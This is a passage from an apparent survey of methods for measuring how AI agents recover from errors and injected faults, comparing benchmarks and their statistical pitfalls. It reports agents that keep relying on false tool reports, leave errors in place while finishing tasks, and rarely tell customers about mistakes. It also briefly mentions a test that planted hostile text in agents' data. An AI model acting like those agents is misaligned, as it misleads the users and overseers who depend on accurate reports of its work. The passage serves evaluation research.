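Restricting the comparison to shared tasks makes the recovery rates depend on which models are compared. A task is shared only if every model makes an error on it, so adding a fourth model could shrink the set and change the rates of the first three. Models can also make different errors on the same shared task. When editing a spreadsheet, one agent might type into the wrong cell and another might overwrite the file.

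The results suggest that models often differ in whether they repair all of their errors on the same task. Duan and colleagues looked at the shared tasks on which at least one of three models repaired all of its errors. Only one model did so on 52.9% of these tasks, and all three did on 7.8%. If the task alone decided how repairable the errors were, the models would have agreed much more often. Chance also plays a part, but we can't tell how much from one run per model and task.

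### Matching runs and adjusting for the model

Zhang and colleagues went furthest in adjusting for the circumstances of an error. They asked whether an agent that returns to the path quickly is more likely to finish the task. From each run, they took the first deviation that began within the first ten steps and checked whether the agent returned within the next three decisions. This gave them 2,230 usable runs.

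They then grouped runs that had the same task and type of instruction and that began to deviate at roughly the same step, after roughly the same progress. They kept only groups that contained both runs that returned in time and runs that did not, which left 1,035 runs on 134 tasks. With this grouping, quick returns can't look helpful only because they happen on easy tasks or early in a run, when plenty of steps remain.

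Overlap weights combine the groups, giving the most influence to those where returning and not returning were both common. In a group with three runs that returned and one that didn't, each returning run gets a weight of 1/4 and the other run gets 3/4, so both sides count equally. With these weights, 25.9% of the runs that returned within three decisions succeeded, compared with 12.8% of those that did not, a difference of 13.2 points (95% interval 8.0 to 18.3).

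The groups did not take the model into account. If stronger models were more often the ones that returned, some of the 13 points would reflect their general skill. Zhang and colleagues therefore also fitted a regression to all 2,230 runs, which in outline is

success = task and instruction + model + step of onset + earlier progress + β × returned in time

The regression includes a fixed effect for each model, a term that absorbs any advantage the model has across all tasks. It also includes one for each combination of task and instruction. The estimate of β, the difference associated with a quick return, was 10.2 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 14.4. The estimate stayed positive when the regression included only runs with all three later decisions on record, and when it included only earlier deviations. Since the regression used about twice as many runs as the matching, the drop from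 13.2 to 10.2 doesn't measure how much of the difference was due to the models.

Zhang and colleagues do not claim that returning quickly caused the extra successes, because they had no control over how hard each error was to recover from. Suppose two agents go wrong at the fourth step of the same task. One opens a neighbouring tab and can return at once. The other ends up several screens deep in an unrelated part of the app and may need most of the 15 actions allowed per run to get back. The first agent is more likely both to return quickly and to succeed, even if returning quickly has no effect of its own.

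They also say that the analysis doesn't rank models by their general competence at recovery, since the models did not start from a common error. The regression couldn't produce such a ranking anyway, because it estimates how much more often runs succeed after a quick return and includes the model terms only to control for differences in skill. A ranking would require estimating how often each model returns when it faces the same deviation.

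Agents also usually failed the task even when they returned to the path. In 1,301 runs the agent returned from every deviation of this kind, but only 408 of those runs (31.4%) succeeded. How quickly the agent returned made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for whether it returned at all. This weakens the case for the "recovery ability" score in GraceBench, which gives full credit for a return in one step, half for two steps and a third for three.

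The differences between models repeat across different subsets of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues split the tasks into two halves 1,000 times and ranked the models by return rate on each half. The average rank correlation between the halves was 0.81 with detailed instructions and 0.83 with short ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings. GPT-5.6 Sol's low return rate is therefore probably not due to just a few tasks. But a model that always makes hard-to-repair errors will also have a low rate on every half, so a repeatable ranking doesn't show that return rate measures repair skill.

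### Errors of unequal difficulty

Comparing agents on shared tasks removes differences in which tasks they got wrong. Matching errors also removes differences in when the error happened and how far the agent had got. Model fixed effects remove any general advantage that is the same on every task. Even after these adjustments, one agent's errors can still be harder to recover from than another's on the same task at the same point.

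Those differences could be large enough to matter. Two agents with the same repair skill might each repair 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones. If 80% of one agent's errors are easy and 45% of the other's are, their recovery rates will be 78% and 57%. That 21-point gap is about as large as the 20.6-point gap between the two Claude models on shared tasks. The true difference between those models could also be larger, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made nearly twice as many errors per run, and if the extra ones were mostly easy, they raised its recovery rate.

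Real errors vary widely in difficulty. In Snorkel AI's data, the repair rate runs from 16% for servers that the system could not find by name to 100% for conflicts between software packages. Published models differ much less, from 70.2% for Nemotron 3 Nano to 87.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. An evaluator could apply every model's repair rates to a common mix of the roughly 80 error types in the data, as with the four kinds in GTAGym. This would help, but errors of the same type can still differ in difficulty. A failed installation, for example, may need one extra option in the command or a different approach to the whole task.

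Some of an error's difficulty is visible as soon as it occurs. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor to judge whether an agent would repair an error, given the task and at most five steps ending at the error. It scored between 73% and 74% for each of three models on macro-F1, which averages accuracy on repaired and unrepaired errors. Evaluators could use such predictions to compare errors of similar difficulty, but this predictor also uses the model's identity and reasoning, so its output mixes the difficulty of the error with the skill of the agent. To measure difficulty alone, evaluators would have to save the error, give it to other agents, and see how they do.

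## Counting only tasks the agent can solve without the fault

When an experimenter introduces the fault, every agent faces the same kind of error, so an agent's score doesn't depend on which mistakes it happens to make. The score still depends on whether the agent could have done the task without the fault. The conditional recovery rate is meant to remove that influence by counting only tasks the agent completes when no fault is introduced.

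### Two runs of the same task

The evaluator works out the rate from pairs of runs:

1. The agent attempts a task with no fault. The experimenter records the seed, a number that fixes the random choices in the setup.
2. The experimenter resets the environment and runs the same agent on the same task with the same seed, this time with a fault.
3. A program checks how each run ended and marks it as a success or a failure.
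4. The evaluator drops every pair whose clean run failed and calculates the share of the remaining faulted runs that succeeded.

Let C be 1 for a pair whose clean run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and let F be the same for the faulted run. Over N pairs,

faulted success rate = ΣF ÷ N

conditional recovery rate = Σ(C × F) ÷ ΣC

The product C × F is 1 only when both the clean run and the faulted run succeed, so a success in the faulted run does not count toward the conditional rate if the clean run failed.

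In one workflow that Sah and colleagues built for UndoBench, the agent renews a customer's subscription. In the faulted run, the payment confirmation goes missing, and the run succeeds only if the agent completes the renewal and the customer pays exactly once.

The two runs are comparable only if they are identical before the fault. In follow-up experiments, Sah and colleagues checked 3,028 pairs in which the clean run succeeded, and the prompts the agent received before the fault were identical in every pair. Under this design, any difference in outcome counts as an effect of the fault. That inference is safe only if the agent would also have succeeded in a second clean run, and often it would not have.

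### Results from UndoBench

The main study uses 12 workflows that the researchers had reserved for testing, from areas such as payments, databases and cloud services. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, ran them in two harnesses with 20 seeds and three ways of handling a failed call:

- Naive retry sends the call again, up to three times.
- Idempotency keys label each call, so that a server that supports them can discard repeats.
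- A local log records what the agent has sent, but the harness can't check it against the server.

Together these make up the 2,880 pairs mentioned earlier. The clean success rate was 83.54%, the faulted success rate was 39.03% and the conditional recovery rate was 46.72%. When a confirmation went missing, the agents failed more than half of the tasks they had completed in the clean run (1,282 pairs).

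Recovery rates varied sharply between workflows, which the average doesn't show. With naive retry, the agents recovered every time in three workflows, never in five, and some of the time in three others. The twelfth had no successful clean runs. One of the three workflows with perfect scores was a software release, where the server rejects a second release tag with the same name, so repeating the call does no harm. In the five workflows with a score of zero, the server accepted repeated calls, and naive retry produced a duplicate in all 400 trials.

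A benchmark with more workflows of the first type would therefore give the same agents a higher conditional rate. Dropping failed clean runs removes tasks that the agent can't do, but not the effect of the tools. The rate also depends on when the fault occurs and on whether every server discards duplicates.

The three ways of handling a failed call are easier to compare than two models are, because all three had the same 802 successful clean runs. The conditional rate was 42.77% with naive retry, 43.89% with the local log and 53.49% with keys. But there were only 12 workflows, and the 95% interval for the advantage of keys over naive retry is 0 to 24 points.

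Sah and colleagues then repeated the experiment with two commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for another 2,880 pairs. The table combines the three ways of handling a failed call:

| Models | Clean success | Faulted success | Conditional recovery | Faulted successes after a failed clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B | 83.5% | 39.0% | 46.7% | 0 |
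| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.7% | 21.1% | 25.5% | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.7% | 20.2% | 25.6% | 5 |

The commercial models completed almost as many clean runs as the small ones but had a conditional rate about half as high. This doesn't establish that they are worse at recovery, because the small models' 42.77% with naive retry falls inside the 95% intervals for both Gemini (3% to 44%) and GLM (0% to 50%). Running the same 12 workflows with more seeds would not narrow these intervals much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of workflows.

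### Whether the agent met the fault

A faulted run provides evidence about recovery only if the agent encountered the fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks with four kinds of fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter that made the call fail, and a plausible but wrong value. Each fault fired at most once, on the first suitable call after a set point in the task.

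Timeouts fired in 99% of trials and wrong values in 97%, because almost any call could trigger them. The other two faults, a missing tool and a renamed parameter, each affected one tool that Kraishan picked from the task's reference solution. Agents didn't always follow that solution, so the missing-tool fault fired in only 71% of trials and the renamed-parameter fault in 74%. Kraishan excluded the trials in which the fault never fired.

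Counting trials in which the agent never calls the affected tool raises the scores of agents that use that tool less. Say two agents each succeed in 90% of runs where they don't encounter the fault and 50% of runs where they do. The first always calls the affected tool, and the second calls it in 70% of runs. Their measured success rates are 50% and 62%, although they cope equally well with the fault.

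This distortion appears in real data. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed a fault injector between agents and their tools, which were connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. They compared each faulted run with a clean run of the same task and seed. In 55 of 450 faulted runs (12.2%), the agent met no fault, and in at least 17 of those it made no tool call. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory, and the AI judge gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Excluding the 55 runs raised the average loss in task-completion score from 60% to 67%.

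Agents can also encounter different numbers of faults. In the same experiment, one harness averaged 8.6 faults per run, while the other two averaged 2.3 and 1.8. The larger of the two models averaged 4.6 and the smaller 3.9. An agent that makes more calls encounters more faults, so Iannillo and colleagues could not fully separate how well a harness handles errors from how many it encounters.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, excluded no runs. Their four agents answered correctly in 45.6% of the 2,100 runs set up with a fault. In 118 of the 2,100, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. Without those runs, the rate would be between 42.4% and 48.3%, depending on how many of them ended in a correct answer. A fault can also fire without having any effect. One kind of fault returned only part of the requested data. In 84 of the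 307 runs where it fired, there was nothing to cut, for example because the result had only one row.

Tests of attacks on agents have the same problem. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) planted hostile text in the data that agents work with, but agents encountered it in only 1,089 of 2,592 runs. Attacks on an agent may rarely succeed because the agent resists them, because it never opens the item with the hostile text, or because it can't do the task. *Claw-Eval* (2026) accounts for exposure by basing its robustness score only on the types of tool that a fault hit.

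Excluding runs that never encountered the fault can bias the results, because exposure depends on the agent's own choices. A weak agent may reach the affected tool only on easy tasks, so its exposed runs will make it look better than it is. Another agent may avoid the tool because it has found a safer route, but it gets no credit for this if those runs are excluded. With a paired design, the evaluator can use a fairer rule and keep only the pairs whose clean run called the affected tool. This would include a few faulted runs with no exposure, but nothing that happened in a faulted run would determine whether it counted.

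An agent can also meet a fault without seeing any evidence that something is wrong. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected a fault only after the agent had solved the clean task, and the fault fired in 1,189 of 1,191 runs. In one test, an airline's booking tool reports a change that it never made. The agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. The agent read the unchanged booking in 44 of those 101 runs, but it read it before relying on the report in only 17. Only those 17 runs can show an agent disregarding evidence it already had.

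The other runs still count when measuring recovery, because checking whether a change took effect is part of noticing an error. But how often agents check depends partly on the interface. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the booking, agents reread it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false report in all 115, up from 76.

### The agent's own clean run as the reference

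Kraishan keeps tasks that the model can't do and compares the state of the environment at the end of a faulted run with its state at the end of the same model's clean run. The agent counts as recovered if the two states match exactly, so a model that always gets a task wrong is not penalized for failing to recover on it.

Models don't always end up in the same state, however, even without a fault. Two clean runs of the same model on the same task matched only 63.3% of the time (95% interval 53% to 73%). The rate was 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning and 41.7% for three of the other models. Kraishan therefore compares the recovery rates with 63.3% instead of 100%:

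| Condition | Runs that matched the clean end state |
|---|---|
| No fault | 63.3% |
| Wrong value | 60.4% |
| Timeout | 59.6% |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% |
| Missing tool | 39.9% |

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. The result with timeouts differed from the real baseline by less than four points, which could be ordinary variation. Assuming that a clean run reproduces perfectly would make it seem that timeouts lowered recovery by 40 points.

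The drop for the missing tool may be partly a selection effect. The 63.3% figure covers clean runs of every task, but the 39.9% figure covers only the 71% of trials in which the agent called the tool. If two clean runs agree less often on those tasks, the missing tool accounts for less than the full 23-point gap.

An agent can also match its clean run and still fail the task. One that makes the same mistake in both runs gets credit for recovery, while one that gets the task right only in the faulted run gets none. The comparison leaves out what the agent tells the user, too. Agents failed to treat the wrong value as a problem in 41% of trials, but an agent that only repeats a wrong number in its answer still leaves the environment in the right state.

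Clean runs can also contain real errors, such as the authentication failures and account balance messages that Kraishan's environments sometimes produced. An agent that handles these badly will fail some clean runs, and the conditional recovery rate excludes those pairs. The agent will then look better at recovery than it is, because some of its failures to recover are not counted.

### Why one clean success is not enough

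Agents complete some tasks only part of the time, so a single success without the fault may be luck. Counting only tasks with such a success would work perfectly if each agent either always or never completed a given task.

For example, suppose an agent completes half of the tasks with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. When a fault occurs, the agent repairs it with probability 0.7, whatever the task, and then completes the task as often as it would have without the fault. Its success rate with faults is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% on the first half and 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% on the second, or 42% overall.

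Now the evaluator keeps only tasks with a successful clean run. Nine in ten reliable tasks pass this filter, but so do three in ten unreliable ones, which means that a quarter of the tasks that remain are unreliable. The conditional recovery rate is 0.75 × 63% + 0.25 × 21% = 52.5%. Requiring three clean successes removes most of the unreliable tasks:

| Tasks the evaluator keeps | Share that are reliable | Measured recovery rate |
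|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 50% | 42% |
| One clean success out of one | 75% | 52.5% |
| Three clean successes out of three | 96% | 61.5% |
| Only the reliable tasks | 100% | 63% |

Even a filter that removes every impossible task gives an estimate of 63% instead of the true repair probability of 70%, because after repairing the fault, the agent still fails one in ten reliable tasks for unrelated reasons. Stricter filters also leave less data. Requiring one clean success keeps 60% of tasks, but requiring three in a row keeps only 38%.

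The conditional rate can still be higher for the agent with more general skill. Suppose a second agent completes every task with probability 0.9 and repairs faults as often as the first. If a single clean run is used to select the tasks, the second agent would score 63%, 10.5 points more than the first.

Agents do change their results this often in practice. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its interface, GPT-5 mini attempted the same 278 tasks twice in one setup. It passed 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome in the second run, so it failed about one in six of the tasks it had passed the first time. A fault with no effect would therefore give this agent a conditional recovery rate of about 84%.

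Setting a model's temperature to 0 to reduce the randomness in its output doesn't solve this. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, two equivalent runs at temperature 0 still had different outcomes on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a software repair benchmark and found that an agent's pass rate could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they used for each task. They recommend several independent runs per task.

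The label "unsolvable" is also unreliable. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Changed versions of the agent later solved seven of those 83 tasks, succeeding in 10 of 664 runs. The changes may not have helped, because an agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing it eight times in a row. An evaluator who excludes tasks the agent fails in a few fault-free runs will therefore exclude some that it can occasionally solve.

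The pairs that a conditional rate leaves out can show how serious the problem is. In the worked example, the agent would succeed in the faulted run in 26% of the pairs where it had failed the clean run. In UndoBench, the small models did this in none of 474 such pairs and the commercial models in 13 of 599 (2%), so clean results there seem much more stable than in the example. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because 240 of the 474 pairs come from a workflow that the small models never completed and 120 from one where they never recovered with either naive retry or keys. Neither workflow could have produced many successes of this kind.

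One remedy is to run each task several times without a fault, as Bjarnason and colleagues advise, and use the extra runs as a baseline. In the worked example, the agent passes a second clean run 75% of the time after passing the first, so its conditional recovery rate of 52.5% should be compared with 75%, not 100%. Dividing 52.5% by 75% gives the true repair probability of 70%, although ratios of success rates can also mislead.

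### Each model has its own set of solvable tasks

Counting only the tasks each agent can solve without the fault usually means that two agents are scored on different tasks. A strong agent that can do harder tasks also has to recover on them, while a weak agent is tested only on easy ones.

A hypothetical benchmark has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. When no fault occurs, a strong agent completes all of them and a weak agent completes only the easy ones. Both recover from 80% of faults on easy tasks, and the strong agent recovers from 40% on hard ones. The conditional rate is then 64% for the strong agent and 80% for the weak one, although the weak agent is no better at recovering on any task.

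Comparing the agents only on tasks that both can solve without the fault is fairer, and in this example both would score 80%. But these are the easy tasks, so the comparison doesn't measure recovery on hard ones, where the strong agent might do very well or very badly.

Sah and colleagues compared their two small models on the ten workflows that both could do. The 3-billion-parameter model had a conditional recovery rate of 54.17%, and the 8-billion-parameter model had 44.50%. The difference may be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 27 points in favour of the smaller model to 8 points in favour of the larger one.

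The counts behind this comparison are inconsistent with the study's results for individual workflows. The counts total 2,010 pairs with a successful clean run, but the workflow results imply at least 2,166 such pairs in any ten of the eleven workflows that the models completed. Until someone explains the difference, the comparison is weak evidence even that the two models are similar.

The sets of tasks that different models can solve can differ greatly in one test and very little in another. In a study by He and colleagues, five models each solved 18 to 22 of 30 cases in a test about options for ordered products, but 29 or 30 in a test about return dates. When the researchers repeated their analysis on only the cases that all the models had solved, the models still differed in how often contrary evidence appeared before they used the false information. Reporting both analyses, as they did,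 lets readers see whether the choice of tasks affects a result.

No choice of common set helps with a task that no agent completes. In UndoBench, no agent solved a storage workflow that requires replacing a file uploaded in pieces. With no successful clean runs, the conditional recovery rate for that workflow would be zero divided by zero. In *What Counts as the Same Task?*, the corresponding rate for one model on banking tasks was also undefined, because the cases left after the researchers' exclusions included none that the model had completed cleanly.

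Dropping such a task also hides any damage the agents do on it. When the small models ran the storage workflow with idempotency keys, they created duplicates in 36 of 80 faulted runs. Those duplicates don't affect the conditional rate, so Sah and colleagues recommend reading that rate alongside the faulted success rate for all runs.

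## Starting every agent from the same broken state

Agents make different errors on their own, and they can solve different sets of tasks. Evaluators can avoid both problems by using a matched state, which is a saved environment and history from which several agents continue after the same error.

For the supplier's invoice, the matched state might be a payment list with two $400 payments and a history in which an agent paid, saw a timeout and paid again. Every agent would take over at that point, with the same $400 to get back and the same bookkeeping to do.

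### Saving an error and restoring it

The method has five steps:

1. An agent attempts a task while the experimenter records each action and each reply.
2. The experimenter finds an error in the recording and saves the environment and the history from just after it.
3. Before each test, the experimenter restores a fresh copy of the environment and checks it against the original.
4. A new agent receives the task and the history and carries on with the same tools.
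5. The experimenter checks whether the agent undid the error, whether it finished the task, or both.

The check on the restored copy matters because environments don't always come back the same. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds each state by replaying the recorded clicks, keystrokes and commands on a fresh desktop. It switches off automatic updates and notifications, which could change the outcome, and requires each replay to reproduce the recorded state. Dokme and colleagues compare tool outputs, database values and hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data, and excluded 15 candidate errors that failed the check.

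Two desktops can look identical in screenshots even when a hidden settings file differs. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) therefore also test states by replaying actions from them. They first replay an agent's successful run several times and keep it only if it succeeds every time. Then they push the agent off course and let it try to return to an earlier point. To judge the attempt, they replay the rest of the original run from wherever the agent ended up and check whether the task still succeeds.

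A matched state gives every agent the same error and the same amount of remaining work, so the mix of easy and hard errors can no longer favour one of them. But finishing the task still takes general skill. In the earlier example, both agents already faced the same fault with 15 steps left, and one finished 64% of its runs while the other finished 44%, so a matched state would not have closed that gap.

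### Picking up a failed run

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a simple version of the method. Letta had a weak model, gpt-4o-mini, attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and kept only the failed runs. Five stronger models then continued from the files gpt-4o-mini had left behind, with its actions in their history.

The five models solved an average of 26.3% of tasks from a fresh start and 11.2% in recovery, and their ranking changed. Claude 4 Sonnet came first from a fresh start, with 34.8%, but third in recovery. GPT-5 scored 20.2% from a fresh start, which must have put it fourth, given the average and the other scores, but it came first in recovery. Letta concluded that recovery is a separate capability, and the conference abstract *Recovery-Bench* draws the same conclusion from GPT-5's result.

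The drop from 26.3% to 11.2% may overstate the effect of starting from a failed run. Keeping only the tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed removes the easiest ones, and Letta does not say whether the fresh average covers all of Terminal-Bench or only the tasks that remained. Suppose it covers all of them, gpt-4o-mini solved 10%, and the five models solve 90% of the tasks it solved. From a fresh start, they would have solved about 19% of the remaining tasks, and the failed run would account for a drop of about 8 points instead of 15.

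The same problem could affect the ranking. If Claude 4 Sonnet led mostly because of easy tasks, it would rank lower on the harder ones even with a fresh start. Fresh runs on exactly the tasks used for recovery would settle both questions.

Letta also varied what the second agent inherited:

- only the environment that the failed run had left behind;
- the environment and a summary of the earlier actions;
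- the environment and the full list of earlier actions.

Agents performed best when given only the environment and worst when given the full history. Task selection can't explain this, because all three versions started from the same failed runs. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the history, which contains the failed agent's mistaken actions and could lead the next agent to repeat them. A harness that trims or summarises old steps could raise a model's recovery score without changing the model.

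The harness probably affected the fresh scores too. In the same month, Letta reported that its own agent scored 42.5% on Terminal-Bench, in a comparison with other agents using Claude 4 Sonnet. That is almost 8 points higher than the model's fresh-start score in Recovery-Bench.

All five models are now old, and Letta does not seem to have repeated the test with newer ones. Letta's *Context-Bench*, a leaderboard updated in February 2026, ranks newer models on a different skill, finding and managing information across files. GPT-5.5 is listed at 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in OpenAI's Codex harness. That figure isn't comparable with the 34.8%, which comes from a different version of the tasks, but many of the tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed may now be easy. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removes tasks that all the latest models solve five times out of five.

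### One error at a time

A failed run can contain several mistakes, and Letta did not check whether each environment could still be repaired. SecondChance avoids both problems by starting from single errors. Dokme and colleagues collected 4,568 attempts by ten open-weight models at tasks from three existing benchmarks:

- τ²-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer of a phone company or a bank;
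- BFCL, where it carries out a scripted series of requests;
- AppWorld, where it works across personal apps such as payments and music.

A program replayed every attempt, successful or not, and flagged 1,886 changes that departed from the reference solution. A departure can also be a valid alternative, so a language model checked the selected changes for doubtful cases, and 27 of those were reviewed individually. The selection rule, which produced 129 saved errors, balanced the kinds of error and the sizes of model and ignored which errors later agents repaired. The program found no other unrepaired error in any of the saved states, but it could not detect errors that left no trace in the environment, such as false information given to a customer.

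Twelve models continued from the saved states with four levels of help: none, a one-sentence notice that an earlier action was a mistake, the location of that action, or a repair plan. The plan described the error and, where the researchers had found one, a tested way to undo it. Two of the models, both from OpenAI, were not run on AppWorld. There were 5,760 continuations in total.

Complete recovery was rare. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with a plan. The average over all models was 2% without help and 5% with a plan. The notice and the location made little difference. The models corrected 28 errors in 1,437 runs without help, 33 with the notice, 33 with the location, and 151 with a plan.

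Pooled percentages aren't quite comparable between models, because AppWorld was the hardest of the three for most of them and the two OpenAI models did not run it. The counts below cover only the 75 errors from τ²-bench and BFCL, which all twelve models faced (Gemma lacks one run):

| Model | Corrected, no help | Complete recovery, no help | Corrected, with plan | Complete recovery, with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
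| GPT-6.1-sol | 16 | 12 | 32 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3 | 3 | 13 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1 | 0 | 10 | 7 |

Four of the models each corrected 13 or 14 errors with a plan, but they completed 1, 4, 4 and 10 recoveries. Llama corrected ten errors in τ²-bench but did not meet the customer's request in any of those cases. Llama ties with GPT-5.4-mini for second place when models are ranked by corrections, but is near the bottom when they are ranked by complete recoveries.

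Much of this gap probably comes from general skill, since the tasks were hard for most of these models from the start. The ten open-weight models had succeeded in only 28 of their 298 original attempts at τ²-bench tasks, so undoing an error often returned them to a task they could not do anyway. A corrected-state control measures this more directly.

An agent can also finish a task without correcting the error. In a repeat of the test on 18 τ²-bench errors, with three runs each, GPT-5.5 finished the task in 36 of 54 runs without help and corrected none of the errors. GPT-6.1-sol finished the task in 50 runs and corrected the error in 27. A test that scores only task completion, as Recovery-Bench does, would have counted GPT-5.5's 36 finished runs as recoveries. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 successful continuations left the error in place.

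Models may score low without help because they can't repair errors or because they don't look for them, and both seem to be true. On those 18 τ²-bench errors, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its runs without a plan, while no other model did so in more than 6%, even after a notice. But gpt-oss-20b told the customer in 61% of its runs with a plan and still corrected nothing.

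Bang and colleagues also found that their desktop agents left most of the ability unused. The agents rarely returned to an earlier state when they carried on from an error. The success rate rose more than tenfold when the researchers asked for a particular state and supplied a screenshot of it, along with information the screenshot didn't show. Like the repair plan, this instruction makes recovery easier, because the agent no longer has to notice the error or decide what the right state is.

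### Errors that can be fixed

Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues put each of the 129 errors into one of three groups:

- For 57 errors, they demonstrated a fix by restoring the state and running a series of permitted actions that undid the error.
- For 15, they proved from the environment's own code that no available action could undo it.
- For the other 57, they could do neither, so fixability is unknown.

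The results supported the labels. No model corrected any of the 15 errors labeled impossible, and the models corrected only four of the 57 labeled unknown.

Limiting the analysis to the fixable errors in τ²-bench and BFCL doubles GPT-6.1-sol's rate of complete recovery with a plan from 27% to 54%, because the same 20 recoveries are divided by 37 errors instead of 75. Even among these errors, six of the twelve models fully recovered from fewer than 10% with a plan, and nine corrected none without one.

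Unfixable errors affect the size of the scores here far more than the ranking. Every model faced the same ones, so removing them raises all the scores in the same proportion. If each agent were scored on its own errors, the share that can't be fixed could differ between agents and distort the ranking.

The 54% is probably too high for errors in general. A fix is easier to demonstrate when the error affects one field or one record, and most of the 57 fixable errors are this simple. The unknown group includes 26 AppWorld errors with several effects and 16 wrong values in τ²-bench. All 18 fixable errors in τ²-bench come from 14 phone-company tasks, and 17 of them are actions on the wrong item, such as the wrong phone line.

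Being able to undo an error also doesn't guarantee that the task can be finished. Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a complete recovery for all 19 fixable errors in BFCL, but for only four of the 18 in τ²-bench. GPT-6.1-sol completed 13 of those 18 with a plan, so at least nine of the remaining 14 can be completed. The rest, at most five, may be impossible, so a model that fails on them may have done nothing wrong.

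### Whether the agent could have found out

Some errors are fixable but invisible to the agent. Suppose the payment service charged the supplier's invoice twice but listed only one payment. A refund would undo the error, but the agent could not look up anything showing that one was needed.

SSCBench, by He and colleagues, includes a check for this. They accepted a fault only if they could show that the agent had at least one permitted way to continue that would reveal contrary evidence before the agent first used the false information. The evidence had to come from a source at least as authoritative as the false statement, concern the same booking or order, and contradict the statement given what the agent already knew. They accepted 120 cases, 30 for each of four faults.

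In two of the faults, the evidence of the error arrives together with the false information. For example, a booking shows a return flight that leaves before the outbound one. Every agent could have noticed the error, yet all 149 runs with the false return date relied on that date, and 89 of the 150 runs with a false payment type relied on that payment type.

In the other two faults, the agent may have to look something up. In one, the airline falsely reports that it has changed a booking. GPT-5.6-luna reread the booking before using the report in all 29 runs and relied on the report in only one. DeepSeek-v4-pro never reread the booking in 30 runs and relied on the report every time. Both models faced the same fault, but only GPT-5.6-luna saw evidence against the report.

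If no lookup could have revealed the error, we would learn nothing about the agent from its failure to recover. Matched states also need to be checked for whether a lookup could reveal the error, because a demonstrated fix proves only that the right actions exist. Dokme and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may lack the information to find them.

Late evidence can still help. In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent saw the unchanged booking only after relying on the false report, it had abandoned the report by the end. But when the evidence came earlier, the agent still stood by the report at the end in 14 of 17 runs. He and colleagues don't count a change of mind as recovery, since it doesn't show that the agent repaired what it had already done.

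Some faults leave the agent with nothing to undo. If the payment tool stops working, the agent can't repair it, but it may be able to pay the supplier by bank transfer. The evaluator then has to know whether there is another way to reach the goal. *Hell or High Water* (2025) tests this situation with 830 questions and 4,450 functions that an agent can call to answer them. A function the agent needs becomes unavailable, and the agent has to find a backup plan, which the tested agents struggled to do.

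Recovery here means searching for a different plan, which is close to the planning that any hard task requires. A model may do well because it notices the outage quickly or because it is good at finding the right function among thousands. To separate the two, an evaluator could ask the agent the same question with the unavailable function left out from the start. If the agent still failed, the problem would be finding the backup route rather than recovering from the outage.

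### Whose error the agent inherits

In Recovery-Bench and SecondChance, most or all agents continue from another model's work. This keeps their scores comparable, but the errors may not be ones the tested model would make. GPT-6.1-sol inherited errors from ten open-weight models, most of them much weaker, so its score may not predict how it handles its own mistakes.

An inherited history can also put some models at a disadvantage for technical reasons. In 49 continuations in SecondChance, the model never started because its software rejected the saved history or the model returned no message. Twelve of these were runs of Llama-3.1-8B, whose input format doesn't allow several tool calls at once. Dokme and colleagues count such runs as failures, which fairly measures the whole system but not the model's skill at repair.

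Hu and colleagues had each agent resume its own failures. Six agents worked on long tasks across several desktop applications, and the researchers kept 619 failed runs. They identified the root cause of each failure, which they defined as the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which the task could still have succeeded. Experts repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes so that each history contained only one root cause. The researchers then saved the run at six points, from the root cause to 25 steps later, which produced 2,250 states on 100 tasks.

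Each agent took over its own states with no warning that anything was wrong, and could take up to 100 more steps. The table shows the share of errors that four of the agents noticed, and the share of states from which they completed the task at least once in three attempts:

| Agent | Noticed, 0 steps later | Completed | Noticed, 20 steps later | Completed | Noticed, 25 steps later | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
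| GPT 5.5 | 20.1% | 20.1% | 16.2% | 25.5% | 21.0% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 7.7% | 27.3% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 13.9% | 11.6% | 18.5% | 23.1% | 15.0% | 9.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 24.7% | 6.4% | 32.7% | 4.6% | 21.8% | 2.3% |

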